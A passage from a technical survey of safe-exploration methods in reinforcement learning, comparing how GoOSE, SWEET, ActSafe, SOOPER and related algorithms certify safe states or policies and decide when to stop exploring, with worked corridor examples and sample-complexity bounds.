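The discard in step 6 depends on a change to the optimistic set. A state s can enter it only if some member s′ satisfies

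u(s′) − L·d(s, s′) − ε ≥ h,

while the pessimistic set uses l(s′) with no ε. Once the interval of s′ is at most ε wide, l(s′) is at least u(s′) − ε, so every state that passes the optimistic test through s′ also passes the pessimistic one. After enough readings the agent has therefore either certified the proposal or discarded it.

The table shows how much exploration different requests require in the corridor for an agent that starts with only cell 1 certified. The noise and intervals are the same as in the earlier runs, and ε is 0.1.

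| Proposed cell | Safety readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | certified |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | certified |
| 4 | 15 or 16 | certified |
| 5 | 40 or 41 | certified |
| 6 | 43 or 44 | discarded |

Full exploration under the ε rule also took 43 or 44 readings. GoOSE therefore avoids almost all of these if the oracle proposes cell 2, but none of them if the oracle proposes cell 6.

GoOSE's loop can end without the agent knowing whether the proposal is safe, since the agent may discard a safe state. With ε = 0.5, it discards cell 5 after 12 readings in cell 4, because u(4) is then 1.49 and 1.49 − 1 − 0.5 is negative. Cell 5 is safe, but the agent can't be sure of certifying it at that accuracy. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), which uses GoOSE as a baseline, therefore slightly overstates the stopping rule when it describes the loop as continuing until the agent knows whether the proposal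 is safe or unsafe.

The published loop also has a small flaw in that it checks whether x* has left the optimistic set before it checks whether x* is certified. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a very precise reading narrows the interval of cell 4 to between 1.1 and 1.3. This certifies cell 5, because 1.1 − 1 is positive. But 1.3 − 1 − 0.5 is negative, so cell 5 also leaves the optimistic set, and the agent discards it in the same step that certified it. Checking for certification first, as in step 6 above, avoids this. The oracle should also be able to choose from both certified and optimistic states.

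### What GoOSE guarantees and what it saves

With high probability, the agent visits only safe states. The theorem also limits the total number of safety readings to t*, the same bound as for SafeMDP if that bound is counted in readings instead of moves. It holds for any oracle and any way of ranking the targets because the proof counts readings state by state. Once a state has had a certain number of readings, its interval is no wider than ε and the agent never measures it again, so the order of the readings doesn't affect the maximum total.

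The reward guarantee comes from the oracle. Turchetta and colleagues show that, apart from at most t* safety readings, a deterministic oracle makes the same choices as if it had known some set between R_ε and R_0 from the beginning. If the oracle finds the best state in any set it receives, it finds the best state in this set.

Since GoOSE's worst-case bound is no better than SafeMDP's, the argument for GoOSE depends on how much it improves on SafeMDP in practice. In one experiment, the task was to find a safe path to a fixed goal on maps of Mars. The experiment covered 16 locations, using square maps 100 to 150 cells wide with four start-goal pairs on each. The table gives geometric means relative to SafeMDP.

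| | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest readings, but its exploration route had about 18 times the travel cost of SafeExpOpt-MDP's. For a rover, driving may well take more resources than measuring. Turchetta and colleagues expected this result because SafeExpOpt-MDP tries to keep travel cost low. They suggest that GoOSE could rank distant targets lower. However, GoOSE is guaranteed to find a path if one exists within R_ε, while SafeExpOpt-MDP has no such guarantee.

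On 800 smaller synthetic maps, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many readings as GoOSE. A third experiment involved finding the maximum of a function without measuring it at unsafe points. GoOSE approached the maximum faster than SafeOpt and a later variant, StageOpt, and its advantage was greater in two dimensions than in one. A two-dimensional safe region has a longer boundary, so an agent that explores all of it wastes more readings.

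The oracle, rather than GoOSE itself, determines when exploration as a whole ends, which happens once it stops proposing uncertified states. Suppose the oracle always proposes the cell with the highest upper reward bound, and the bounds are 1.1 for cell 1 and 0.7 for cell 5, as in the counterexample. It proposes cell 1. If the intervals are correct, the upper bound there never falls below the true reward of 1.0, so the oracle never proposes cell 5. If the bound for cell 5 were 1.05, the oracle might eventually propose it, and the agent would take up to 41 readings for a possible gain of 0.05 per step.

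When the goal is fixed, the agent can also decide when to stop by comparing path lengths. Suppose the shortest certified path to the goal takes 30 moves and the shortest path through the optimistic set takes 22. Further exploration can then save at most eight moves per trip, counting only the paths that the agent is sure to learn about at tolerance ε. An operator who needs only one trip should stop if certifying the shortcut would take more than eight moves. If the two lengths are equal, none of the paths counted here is shorter than the certified one.

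### Goals when moves have random outcomes

GoOSE assumes that a move always leads to the intended state. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* removes this assumption for an agent that knows how likely each outcome of a move is but not which states are safe. At every update, the agent applies three operators to its certified set.

The first is the usual Lipschitz expansion, which collects a set I of states that satisfy the safety constraint. The second removes states from which the agent might be unable to return. A state stays in I only if some action has a positive probability of bringing the agent closer to the old certified set and zero probability of taking it out of I. One pass isn't enough, because an unlucky move may end in a state that belongs to I but has no way back, so the agent repeats the pass on the remaining states until it removes none. The agent can then eventually return, with probability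 1, from every state still in the set.

The third operator lets the agent aim for a new state only by an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the set that the second operator produced, so it isn't enough for the intended state to be safe.

This condition can greatly limit what the agent can learn. Suppose a move to the right in the corridor sometimes takes the agent two cells instead of one. The agent must then certify both cell 2 and cell 3 before it leaves cell 1. Readings in cell 1 alone cannot certify cell 3, so the agent stays in cell 1 forever, even though the next four cells are safe. An agent that certified states directly from Gaussian-process intervals might do better, since readings in cell 1 would also give it information about cells 2 and 3.

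The agent chooses its measurements much as GoOSE does, but the published procedure has no step for discarding a goal. It also subtracts ε in both the optimistic and the pessimistic test, so the argument that every proposal is eventually decided no longer works. For example, suppose that moves are exact, g(4) is 1.12, ε is 0.1, and the agent measures only states whose intervals are wider than 0.1. To certify cell 5, it needs l(4) to reach 1.1. After 400 readings, the interval for cell 4 runs from 1.07 to 1.17, so the agent stops measuring and can neither certify cell 5 nor remove it from the optimistic set. Subtracting ε only in the optimistic test, and measuring until the widths are at most ε, would restore GoOSE's argument.

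A variant of the method lowers the safety standard instead of giving up the goal. Whenever the agent finds no target, it multiplies the number of standard deviations in its intervals by 0.99, down to a minimum of 1.45. If the Gaussian process is accurate, a state that only just passes at 1.45 has about a 7% chance of being unsafe. The paper also proposes reporting the number of standard deviations to a user, who can decide whether the goal is worth the risk.

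In the main test with discrete states, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards such as craters. Each move had only a 0.35 probability of its intended outcome. In all 80 trials, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* reached the goal without violating the constraint. A version of GoOSE that checked each intended next state reached the goal in 35% of trials and violated the constraint in the other 65%.

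A second test, with continuous positions and 425 runs per method, shows the drawback of the lower standard. This version does not require a safe way back.

| Method | Reached the goal | Violated safety | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| GoOSE baseline, standard lowered when stuck | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| *Safe Stochastic Explorer* | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, standard lowered when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

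With a fixed standard, the agent neither reached the goal nor broke the constraint in almost a quarter of the runs. Lowering the standard nearly eliminated these runs. The success rate rose by 18 percentage points and the violation rate by 3, or about one extra violation for every six extra successes. That may be a good trade for a robot that pushes jars around a shelf, but not for a rover that one fall would destroy. A rule that discards the goal would have left the violation rate at 6.8%.

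### A threshold on the value of uncertainty: SWEET

Another approach is to explore until the agent can find a near-optimal policy for any reward function without exploring further. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies this setting, in which the agent receives no rewards while it explores and the operator supplies a reward function afterward. In the paper's framework, SWEET, the agent knows the cost of every action in every state but not the probabilities of where each action leads.

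Safety also has a weaker meaning here. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most τ. If a crash costs 1 and τ is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred is safe. Huang and colleagues prove that the agent commits no violations during exploration, in the sense that every policy it uses has an expected cost of at most τ.

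Instead of a seed set, the agent needs a baseline policy π⁰ that is known to be safe by a margin κ, meaning that its expected cost is at most τ − κ. An existing rule-based controller might serve. The agent also needs an error function U(π) that bounds the learned model's error in estimating the value of policy π, for any reward that totals at most 1 per episode.

For a finite number of states, U(π) comes from a value function of its own. The agent assigns an imaginary reward to each action in each state, inversely proportional to the number of times it has tried that action there. It computes how much of this reward π would collect in the learned model, caps the total at 1, and takes four times the square root. A policy that often leads to rarely tried actions therefore has a high U. In each episode, the agent follows the policy with the highest U among those whose estimated cost plus U is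 within τ. Exploration ends when two conditions hold:

estimated cost of π⁰ + U(π⁰) ≤ τ − κ/2, and

U(π) ≤ T for every policy π that the agent currently considers safe.

The first condition is necessary because the agent starts by following only the baseline. U(π⁰) may become small long before the agent knows anything about other policies, and without the first condition the agent could stop then.

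Checking only the safe policies is enough, even if the operator later imposes a different constraint. The proof mixes the baseline with the policy that has the highest U of all, safe or not, so that the agent follows one or the other at random in each episode. As the uncertain policy's share grows from 0 to 1, the sum of cost and U rises by at most 2, and this sum must rise by at least κ/2 before the mixture stops counting as safe. Cost changes linearly with the share, while U is concave and so rises fastest at first. When the mixture reaches the safety limit, U has therefore made at least a fraction κ/4 of its total rise. The mixture is still safe at that point, so its U is at most T, and no policy can have a U above 4T/κ.

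### How small the threshold must be

The threshold depends on how much room the constraints leave. Let M be the difference between τ and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, and let M_min be a lower limit on this difference for all constraints the operator may impose, including later ones. To lose at most η of the best achievable reward, the agent uses

T = M·m / 2, where m = min( η/2, M_min/2, η·M_min/5, τ/4, κ/16 ).

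Up to logarithmic factors and a constant, the number of episodes is at most

H·|S|·|A|·(|S| + log(1/Δ)) · [ 1/(M²·m²) + 1/κ² ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and Δ is the failure probability.

For example, suppose τ is 0.5, the baseline's expected cost is 0.3 and the lowest possible cost is 0.1. Then κ is 0.2 and M is 0.4. If M_min is also 0.4 and η is 0.1, m is 0.008 and T is 0.0016. For a small problem with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and Δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.8 billion episodes, even without the omitted factors. Like SafeMDP's bound, it is mainly useful for showing how the number of episodes grows, and is unsuitable for planning a mission.

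The title's claim of "nearly no additional sample complexity" is accurate for how the bound grows with the numbers of states, actions and steps and with the permitted loss, but it leaves out the effect of a tight constraint. In the example, the same formula without a safety constraint gives about 46 million episodes, so the constraint makes the bound 39 times as large. If the baseline's expected cost were 0.48 instead of 0.3, κ would be 0.02 and the bound would be another 41 times as large.

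Huang and colleagues also extend the method to problems with many states, where the transitions have a simple hidden structure described by d features. The bound then no longer depends on the number of states. But the agent has to take some random actions during exploration, and κ must leave room for their effect on safety, which adds a factor of 1/κ² to the main term.

### What happens when the goal changes

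The four methods give different answers when an operator sends a new request after exploration has stopped.

| Method | Can exploration resume? | If the goal changes | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | yes, if the gap grows again | agent recomputes both values | possible local optimum, with no bound on the loss |
| GoOSE | yes, with the next proposal | agent keeps its certified set and extends it if necessary | the oracle's error, and safe states it can't certify at tolerance ε |
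| *Safe Stochastic Explorer* | yes, with the next goal | as for GoOSE, if the hazards have not moved | states that random moves put out of reach, and errors in the assumed probabilities |
| SWEET | not needed for a new reward | agent plans again from the same model | a reward loss of up to η |

GoOSE spreads its exploration over the requests. In the corridor, if an operator asks for cells 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn, the agent takes 43 or 44 readings in total, the same as for full exploration at the start. If the operator only needs cell 2, the agent takes one reading. SWEET does all its exploration before the first request, which makes sense if many different tasks will follow, or if exploration is possible only during a test period.

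A discarded proposal in GoOSE normally stays discarded, because the upper bounds never rise. The operator can have the agent reconsider it by choosing a smaller ε, and all the earlier readings still count. In the run with ε = 0.5, the agent discarded cell 5 after 12 readings in cell 4. With ε = 0.1, it would need only 13 more readings to certify the cell. Similarly, SWEET's model does not cover every later demand, since a smaller permitted loss η, or a constraint with less room than M_min, requires a lower threshold T and so more episodes.

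An agent can resume exploration only if it can still get back to the edge of its certified set. GoOSE and the discrete version of *Safe Stochastic Explorer* ensure this by requiring a safe return path before the agent enters a state. The continuous version drops that requirement, so the agent may reach its first goal and then have no safe route to the next.

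## Stopping in continuous systems and over sets of policies

Most of the stopping tests described so far require the agent to list its states and to know where each action leads. A drone cannot list its states because its position, angle and speed vary continuously, and it cannot know where each action leads because wind changes how it responds to a given thrust. Even *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, which has a version for continuous positions, requires the agent to know how likely each outcome of a move is.

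When the dynamics are unknown, whether a state is safe depends on what the agent does next and how the system responds. A car three metres from a wall is safe at walking pace on a dry road, but perhaps not on ice. Instead of individual states, the agent therefore certifies either a region together with a backup controller that keeps it inside, or a set of whole policies that satisfy the constraint under every model of the dynamics consistent with the data so far.

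### A region with a backup controller

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, certify a region of attraction. Under a given policy, the system never leaves this region and eventually reaches a goal state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The agent starts with a rough physical model and a policy that works close to the goal, and uses a Gaussian process to learn how much the real system differs from the model.

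The certificate uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers v in one step from every state where v is at most c (other than the goal), those states form a region of attraction. As with the invariance test in ES2, checking one step from each state is enough to cover all future steps.

The agent can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid fine enough that every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. It also doesn't know exactly where a step leads, so it uses u(x), an upper bound on the value of v after one step from x. The test at each grid point is

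u(x) < v(x) − L_Δ · τ,

where L_Δ combines the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. If all three constants are 1, L_Δ is 3, and with τ = 0.01 the value of v must fall by more than 0.03. Suppose v is 1 at some grid point and the model predicts 0.90 after one step. If the prediction could be off by 0.05, u is 0.95 and the point passes. If it could be off by 0.08, u is 0.98 and the agent needs more data.

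The grid limits the method to small systems. If each state variable ranges from −1 to 1 and distance is the sum of the differences in all variables, a grid with τ = 0.01 needs 40,000 points for two variables. It needs about 26 billion for a car with four variables and almost 5 × 10¹⁶ for a drone with six.

The agent chooses the policy and the level c together to make the region as large as possible. It then takes measurements that keep it inside the region, updates the model and optimises again. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an agent that gathers data at informative, safe points eventually explores fully, in a sense that depends on the chosen v. In their illustrative run, the region reached its largest size after 30 measurements, and their simulated pendulum never fell over.

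The dependence on v matters because the region is a level set of v and expands in all directions at once, so one failing state on its edge stops the expansion everywhere. For example, the pendulum might recover easily from a large tilt to the left, but the agent can't certify that state if a state on the right with the same value of v fails the test.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) applies the backup idea to short plans instead. In model predictive control, the agent plans a few steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. Koller and colleagues require every plan to end in a terminal set, where a safe controller can take over. If the agent finds no new plan at the next step, it can finish the old one. Like the return path in SafeMDP, the rest of the old plan keeps the agent safe, but it doesn't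 show whether the agent has explored enough.

### When neither the zone nor the model can improve

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) defines the end of exploration as a fixed point. Its model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The method certifies a feasible zone, which is a set of state-action pairs. All states in the zone satisfy a known constraint, and every possible next state is also in the zone.

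The zone and the model depend on each other. A more precise model leaves fewer possible next states, so more pairs qualify for the zone. A larger zone lets the agent collect data in more places, which makes the model more precise. The method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Collect data in the zone and remove every transition that the data and the Lipschitz condition rule out.

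Exploration ends at an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as possible under the model and the model is as precise as possible given data from the zone. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks, the model never becomes less precise, and both converge to such an equilibrium.

For example, an agent might move along a track from 0 to 10, with a drop beyond 10. Its only action, "retreat", always takes it back to 0, but the agent knows only that if two starting points are a distance d apart, their next positions differ by at most 2d.

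Suppose the agent has certified the positions from 0 to 1 and measured the action throughout. From a position x beyond 1, it might land anywhere up to 2(x − 1). From 2 it lands at 2 or lower, so the zone can extend to 2. The zone can't extend further yet, because from 2.1 the agent might land at 2.2, from there at 2.4, and eventually go over the drop. Later extensions take the zone to 4, 8 and finally 10, the whole track.

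If the agent has certified only position 0 at the start, then from position x it might land anywhere up to 2x. No position except 0 qualifies, so the agent is at an equilibrium immediately, even though the whole track is safe. An equilibrium is the limit of what the agent can certify from its starting zone, and a slightly larger starting zone may lead to a much larger equilibrium.

Finding the most precise model in step 2 is as hard as the clique decision problem, which is NP-hard. The practical algorithm therefore uses a simpler condition that removes only some of the excluded transitions. The agent remains safe, but the zone may stop growing before it reaches the true equilibrium. In experiments on classic control tasks, the agent violated no constraints and needed only a few iterations. Yang and colleagues also assume that a run can start in any state, which is easier to arrange on a test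 rig than with a drone in flight.

### Certifying whole policies: ActSafe

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, certify policies instead of regions. Their agent acts in episodes of T steps. It knows the reward and the cost of each action in each state, but not the dynamics. As in SWEET, safety is a limit on the expected total cost per episode, here d. The agent starts with a seed set of policies that meet this limit, and it certifies another policy π if some certified policy π′ satisfies

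P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model, and D bounds how much the costs of the two policies can differ. This is the same rule as in the corridor, but with costs instead of safety values. P replaces the confidence bound at the certified cell, and D replaces L times the distance.

During exploration the agent ignores the reward. In each episode it runs the certified policy that could pass through the most uncertain parts of the model, assuming the plausible dynamics most favourable to that aim. After n* episodes it switches to reward. There is no test on the data, because the theorem states in advance how large n* must be:

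n* / (Γ·β⁴) ≥ c · (H + 1) · T⁶ / ε².

Here H is the number of times the set of policies expands, and c depends on the noise, the number of state variables and the size of the rewards and costs. From then on, the policy with the highest guaranteed reward is within ε of the best policy that the agent could certify in H expansions if it knew all costs to within ε.

Like the earlier bounds, this one is far too large to use as a schedule. For a system with one state variable, unit noise, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1, c is about 23. With ten-step episodes, one expansion and ε = 1, the right-hand side is about 46 million, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by 64. In the tests on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole, As and colleagues let the agent explore for ten episodes.

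ActSafe incurred no safety costs in those ten episodes. A version that planned with the average model and ignored its uncertainty was unsafe, and so was OPAX, an exploration method without constraints. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than both.

As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on tasks with camera images, using neural networks instead of the Gaussian process. Each agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any safety requirement, less than 5% of the total. In three tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued only the reward, and violated the constraint once.

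The practical version accepts any policy whose own worst-case expected cost is at most d. These policies aren't necessarily a subset of the certified set, although As and colleagues describe them as one, because a policy that meets this condition may be far from every certified policy. Such a policy is still safe if the confidence intervals are accurate, because the true dynamics are then among the plausible models, but the theorem about reward concerns the original set.

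### Learning in a single run without resets

ActSafe requires the system to be reset after every episode. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. The method uses a known safe set of states in which a backup controller can keep the agent indefinitely. It certifies an H-step policy if, under every plausible model and every possible disturbance, the policy satisfies the constraints throughout and ends in the safe set.

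Exploration is sufficient when the agent can carry out every policy that is truly safe with a margin ε and connected to the certified ones. The agent may first need to take a few steps inside the safe set to reach the policy's starting point. Two policies are connected if a continuous series of safe policies links them. Suppose a motorcycle can clear a ditch at full speed and jump back. Standing still and making the full jump are both safe, but at some speed in between the motorcycle lands in the ditch. A learner that raises its speed gradually can't discover the jump safely, so the definition doesn't require the jump.

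Exploration stops when no certified policy could lead, under any plausible model, to a state and action where the model's uncertainty is at least ε_d. This resembles the η rule for controlled stochastic dynamics, but here the agent can't be sure of reaching the uncertain state and action, because it doesn't know the dynamics that would take it there. Prajapat and colleagues show that it learns something either way. If the agent stays close to the planned path, it takes a measurement at the uncertain state and action. If it drifts away, the model must have been wrong at some step along the route, and the agent has data from that step.

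The second case requires a finer tolerance ε_c for the measurements, because small errors grow along the path. Without disturbances, the relation is

ε_d = ε_c · [ 1 + L_w · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(H−1)) ], where q = L + L_w.

L and L_w limit how quickly the dynamics and the model's uncertainty change between nearby states. With q = 1.2 and L_w = 0.1, ε_d is about 20 times ε_c for a 20-step plan and about 735 times ε_c for a 40-step plan. The bound on the number of planning rounds grows with 1/ε_c², so going from 20 to 40 steps with the same ε_d makes the bound about 1,400 times as large.

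Prajapat and colleagues also give a version that takes reward into account, SageDynX. It stops when

best pessimistic reward ≥ best optimistic reward − K·ε,

where K is a constant greater than 10. The pessimistic value is a lower bound on what a certified policy will earn. The optimistic value is the most that any policy could earn if the most favourable plausible model were true. This is the value-gap test from the previous section, with the uncertainty now in the dynamics. The final policy is within K·ε of the best safe, connected policy over the next H steps, provided that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe set to within ε_c.

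The paper also includes a lower bound, which is rare in this field. For the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, every algorithm with this kind of guarantee needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as 1/ε² times a power of log(1/ε). The 1/ε² factor is therefore unavoidable, but the lower bound and SageDynX's upper bound have different powers of the logarithm. For a drone with six state variables, the exponent is 3 in the lower bound and 12 in the upper bound. At ε = 0.1, this difference alone separates the bounds by a factor of about 1,800.

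Prajapat and colleagues simulated a drone tracking a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances and a car following a race track. They measured regret by the distance from an agent that knew the dynamics exactly, averaged over ten runs. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of a two-stage agent that explored first and then pursued the reward. But the two-stage agent explored for a fixed 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, so its regret partly reflects those choices. With a good stopping test, it might have switched to pursuing the reward sooner.

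### Stopping when no safe policy is informative enough

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to episodes and expected costs, but their agent pursues reward from the start. Before learning, it draws M sample models of the dynamics from the Gaussian process. In each episode it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the average model, subject to two constraints:

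- expected cost ≤ d − m under each of the M sample models
- expected total uncertainty along the trajectory ≥ a threshold.

The margin m allows for the difference between the true dynamics and the nearest sample. If the policy with the highest reward already passes through enough uncertain places, the exploration constraint changes nothing. Otherwise the agent gives up some reward for information. It stops exploring when no policy meets both constraints, then drops the exploration constraint and returns the safe policy with the highest expected reward.

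This test makes sense only if the safety constraint, taken alone, can always be met. Otherwise the agent might stop after learning little, because it had run out of safe policies. Vignola and colleagues assume that the agent starts with at least one policy whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under every model in an initial range, where Δ is a positive safety margin. The algorithm first clips the samples to that range, then clips them again after each episode to the latest confidence intervals. If the intervals are correct, they all contain the true dynamics and therefore overlap, so clipping never moves a sample out of the initial range.

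The starting policy thus has a cost of at most d − Δ under every sample, in every episode. The designer draws enough samples to make m smaller than Δ, so this policy always meets the safety constraint. If the agent finds no policy that meets both constraints, the exploration constraint must be the reason. Every policy that meets the safety constraint then has low uncertainty, so the agent can predict its reward and cost accurately. Vignola and colleagues prove that the agent stops after finitely many episodes and that its final policy is within ε of the best connected policy that stays below the cost limit by some margin.

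The theoretical settings are again extreme. With episodes of 100 steps, four state variables, process noise of 0.1, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and Δ = 1, at least one sample must match the true dynamics to within 0.000005 everywhere. Even if a random draw from the prior had a 5% chance of being that close to the prior mean in each variable, the formula could require about 1.5 billion samples for a moderately complex system. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

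The exploration threshold is also very small. With ε = 1, rewards of at most 1 per step and a confidence factor of 3, the total uncertainty over the episode must fall below 0.00017 before the agent stops exploring. In the pendulum experiment, Vignola and colleagues found that a higher threshold could speed up learning.

On the pendulum, their agent reached an optimal policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, which explored for three and five episodes before they began optimizing reward. On a real remote-controlled race car running at 60 Hz, it started from a policy learned offline, improved the reward and stayed within the cost limit in all three runs. A version that enforced the limit only on the average cost estimate incurred higher costs.

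### The case against a separate phase

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, reject the separate exploration phase. Three of them had also worked on ActSafe. They argue that the phase wastes computation and trials because the agent first has to learn an exploration policy unrelated to its task. They also object that the usual guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent may perform arbitrarily badly until it switches to it.

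The second objection concerns the difference between simple and cumulative regret. Simple regret is how much less reward the final policy earns than the best safe policy. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall over all episodes. Suppose the best safe policy earns 100 per episode, and an agent earns nothing in 200 episodes of exploration and 99 in each of the next 800. Its simple regret is 1, but its cumulative regret is 20,800, or about 21 per episode. Cumulative regret is the relevant measure for a robot that learns on the job.

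The SOOPER algorithm relies on a prior policy, a cautious policy that is safe from the start and might come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. If the total is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the prior policy.

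For example, suppose the cost limit d is 5, the agent has incurred a cost of 2, and the estimate of future cost, discounted to the start of the episode, is 2.7. The total is 4.7, which is below d, so the agent continues with its own policy. If the model were less certain and the estimate were 3.6, the total would be 5.6 and the prior policy would take over. As the agent collects data, the pessimistic estimates fall and it can follow its own policy for longer, so the set of safe behaviour expands without a separate expansion phase.

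The agent learns its own policy in simulated episodes based on the learned model. A simulated episode ends at the point where the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there. It therefore has an incentive to avoid the handover whenever it can safely earn more. At every other step it maximises

reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) · model uncertainty.

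The uncertainty bonuses encourage the agent to find out which safe policies earn the most and to collect data that make more policies safe to use, even where the reward looks poor. Since SOOPER combines the reward and both bonuses in one objective, it needs no rule for switching between them. The bonuses shrink as the model improves, so exploration fades out.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode satisfies the limit on expected cost and that cumulative regret over N episodes grows roughly as √N times a term for the complexity of the dynamics. If that term grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode tends to zero.

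These guarantees require a prior policy that satisfies the cost limit under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its expected future cost must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This second condition is much stronger than ActSafe's requirement of a few policies that are safe from the usual starting states. It matters because SOOPER may take the agent to states that the prior policy would have avoided, and the prior policy must perform well from there. A driving policy that is safe because it keeps well clear of obstacles, for example, may be bad at steering away from one at close range.

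The handover rule can also be stricter than the constraint. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.5. A policy that collides in 30% of episodes satisfies the constraint on average. But after a collision, the agent has exceeded the limit and has to follow the prior policy for the rest of the episode, however accurate its model is.

In five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and earned at least as much reward as every other method that stayed within it. On a real race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER's average over five runs was roughly double the prior policy's reward, and its average cost did not exceed the limit. The main experiments compare SOOPER with SAILR, which also has a backup policy, and with two general methods for constrained problems. None of these has a separate expansion phase, so the results support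 SOOPER as an algorithm but do not test the objection to such phases.

| Method | What the agent certifies | What ends exploration | What it needs at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | region of attraction | region has reached its largest size | Lyapunov function, policy that works near the goal |
| Yang and colleagues | feasible zone | neither zone nor model can improve | model that includes the true dynamics |
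| As and colleagues | set of policies | fixed number of episodes | some safe policies |
| Prajapat and colleagues | policies that end in a safe set | no informative place left, or a small reward gap | safe set with a backup controller |
| Vignola and colleagues | policies safe under all samples | no safe policy is informative enough | one policy that is safe by a margin |
| Wendl and colleagues | each action, given the prior policy | no fixed end, the bonus fades | prior policy that is safe from every state |

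### What a two-phase method offers in reply

The comparisons by Prajapat et al. and Vignola et al. partly support the objection, since an agent that pursued reward while exploring did better than one that postponed it. However, both papers' algorithms have a stopping test. The objection is therefore an argument against ignoring reward during exploration, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should have a stopping rule.

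A two-phase method can also limit cumulative regret if the designer knows the number of episodes N in advance. Suppose exploration to tolerance ε takes about A/ε² episodes, each of which loses at most R, and every later episode loses at most ε. The total loss is then at most

A·R/ε² + N·ε.

Choosing ε in proportion to 1/N^(1/3) balances the two terms, and their sum then grows as N^(2/3), ignoring slowly growing factors. This total is measured against the best policy that the agent can certify at that tolerance. With 1,000 times as many episodes, this bound becomes 100 times as large, while SOOPER's √N bound becomes about 32 times as large. Even so, an agent with separate phases need not perform arbitrarily badly over all N episodes.

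Whether the reward lost during exploration matters depends on where the agent explores. A car company that tests on a closed track loses little if the car ignores lap times for a week. As with SWEET, the data may also be useful for later tasks. In ActSafe's pendulum test, the agent learned the model before it received the reward function, and could then plan the swing-up without further trials. SOOPER's bonus also leads the agent to uncertain places, but its objective combines the bonus with the reward for the current task, so the agent may collect less data in places it needn't visit for that task.

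Wendl and colleagues derive formulas for the two weights λ in SOOPER's single objective, but Vignola and colleagues point out that bonuses of this kind need careful tuning in practice. If the weight is too high, the agent explores places that don't matter, and if it is too low, the agent settles too early on a mediocre policy. A separate exploration phase replaces the weight with a duration, which the designer also has to choose well. Vignola and colleagues' exploration constraint requires a threshold instead, and their pendulum results show that its value affects the speed of learning.

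With a stopping test, the operator also knows when to stop changing the policy. A bound on cumulative regret limits only the total over all episodes, so it doesn't identify an episode after which every policy is good enough. When Vignola and colleagues' agent finds no sufficiently informative safe policy, or when SageDynX finds a small enough gap in reward, the operator has a bound on how much the current policy can lose. An inspector who has to approve one version of a car's software can use that bound.

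## Why stopping early need not cost safety, and when safety fails

A bound on lost reward is of little use to an inspector unless the approved policy is also safe. Agents that keep a certified set of states can stop exploring at any time without losing their safety guarantee. Wachi and Sui note that ES2 and P-ES2 do not affect safety. This follows from the induction that proves every certified state safe. The guarantee still depends on several assumptions, and experiments with SafeOpt show that safety can fail when a designer gets one of them wrong.

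### Safety at any stopping time

By that induction, the seed set is safe and each update adds only safe states, provided that the intervals are correct and L is large enough. An agent that enters only certified states is therefore safe after any number of updates. This argument does not depend on the test that ends exploration. If ES2 or P-ES2 stops an agent too soon because the optimistic set is still small, the agent loses reward but stays safe.

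Stopping early can even reduce the danger if some interval is wrong. The certified set never shrinks, so the set at an early stop is a subset of what the agent would have certified later. Stopping therefore avoids any false certificates the agent would have issued afterward.

After exploration stops, the policy used to pursue reward must keep the agent inside the certified set forever. Under ES2, the agent moves only within Y, which is invariant under the candidate policy, so it always has a permitted move. An agent that plans over the whole certified set also needs a certified next state wherever it goes. The return condition usually provides one, but the rule that admits states only one move at a time can leave some states without one.

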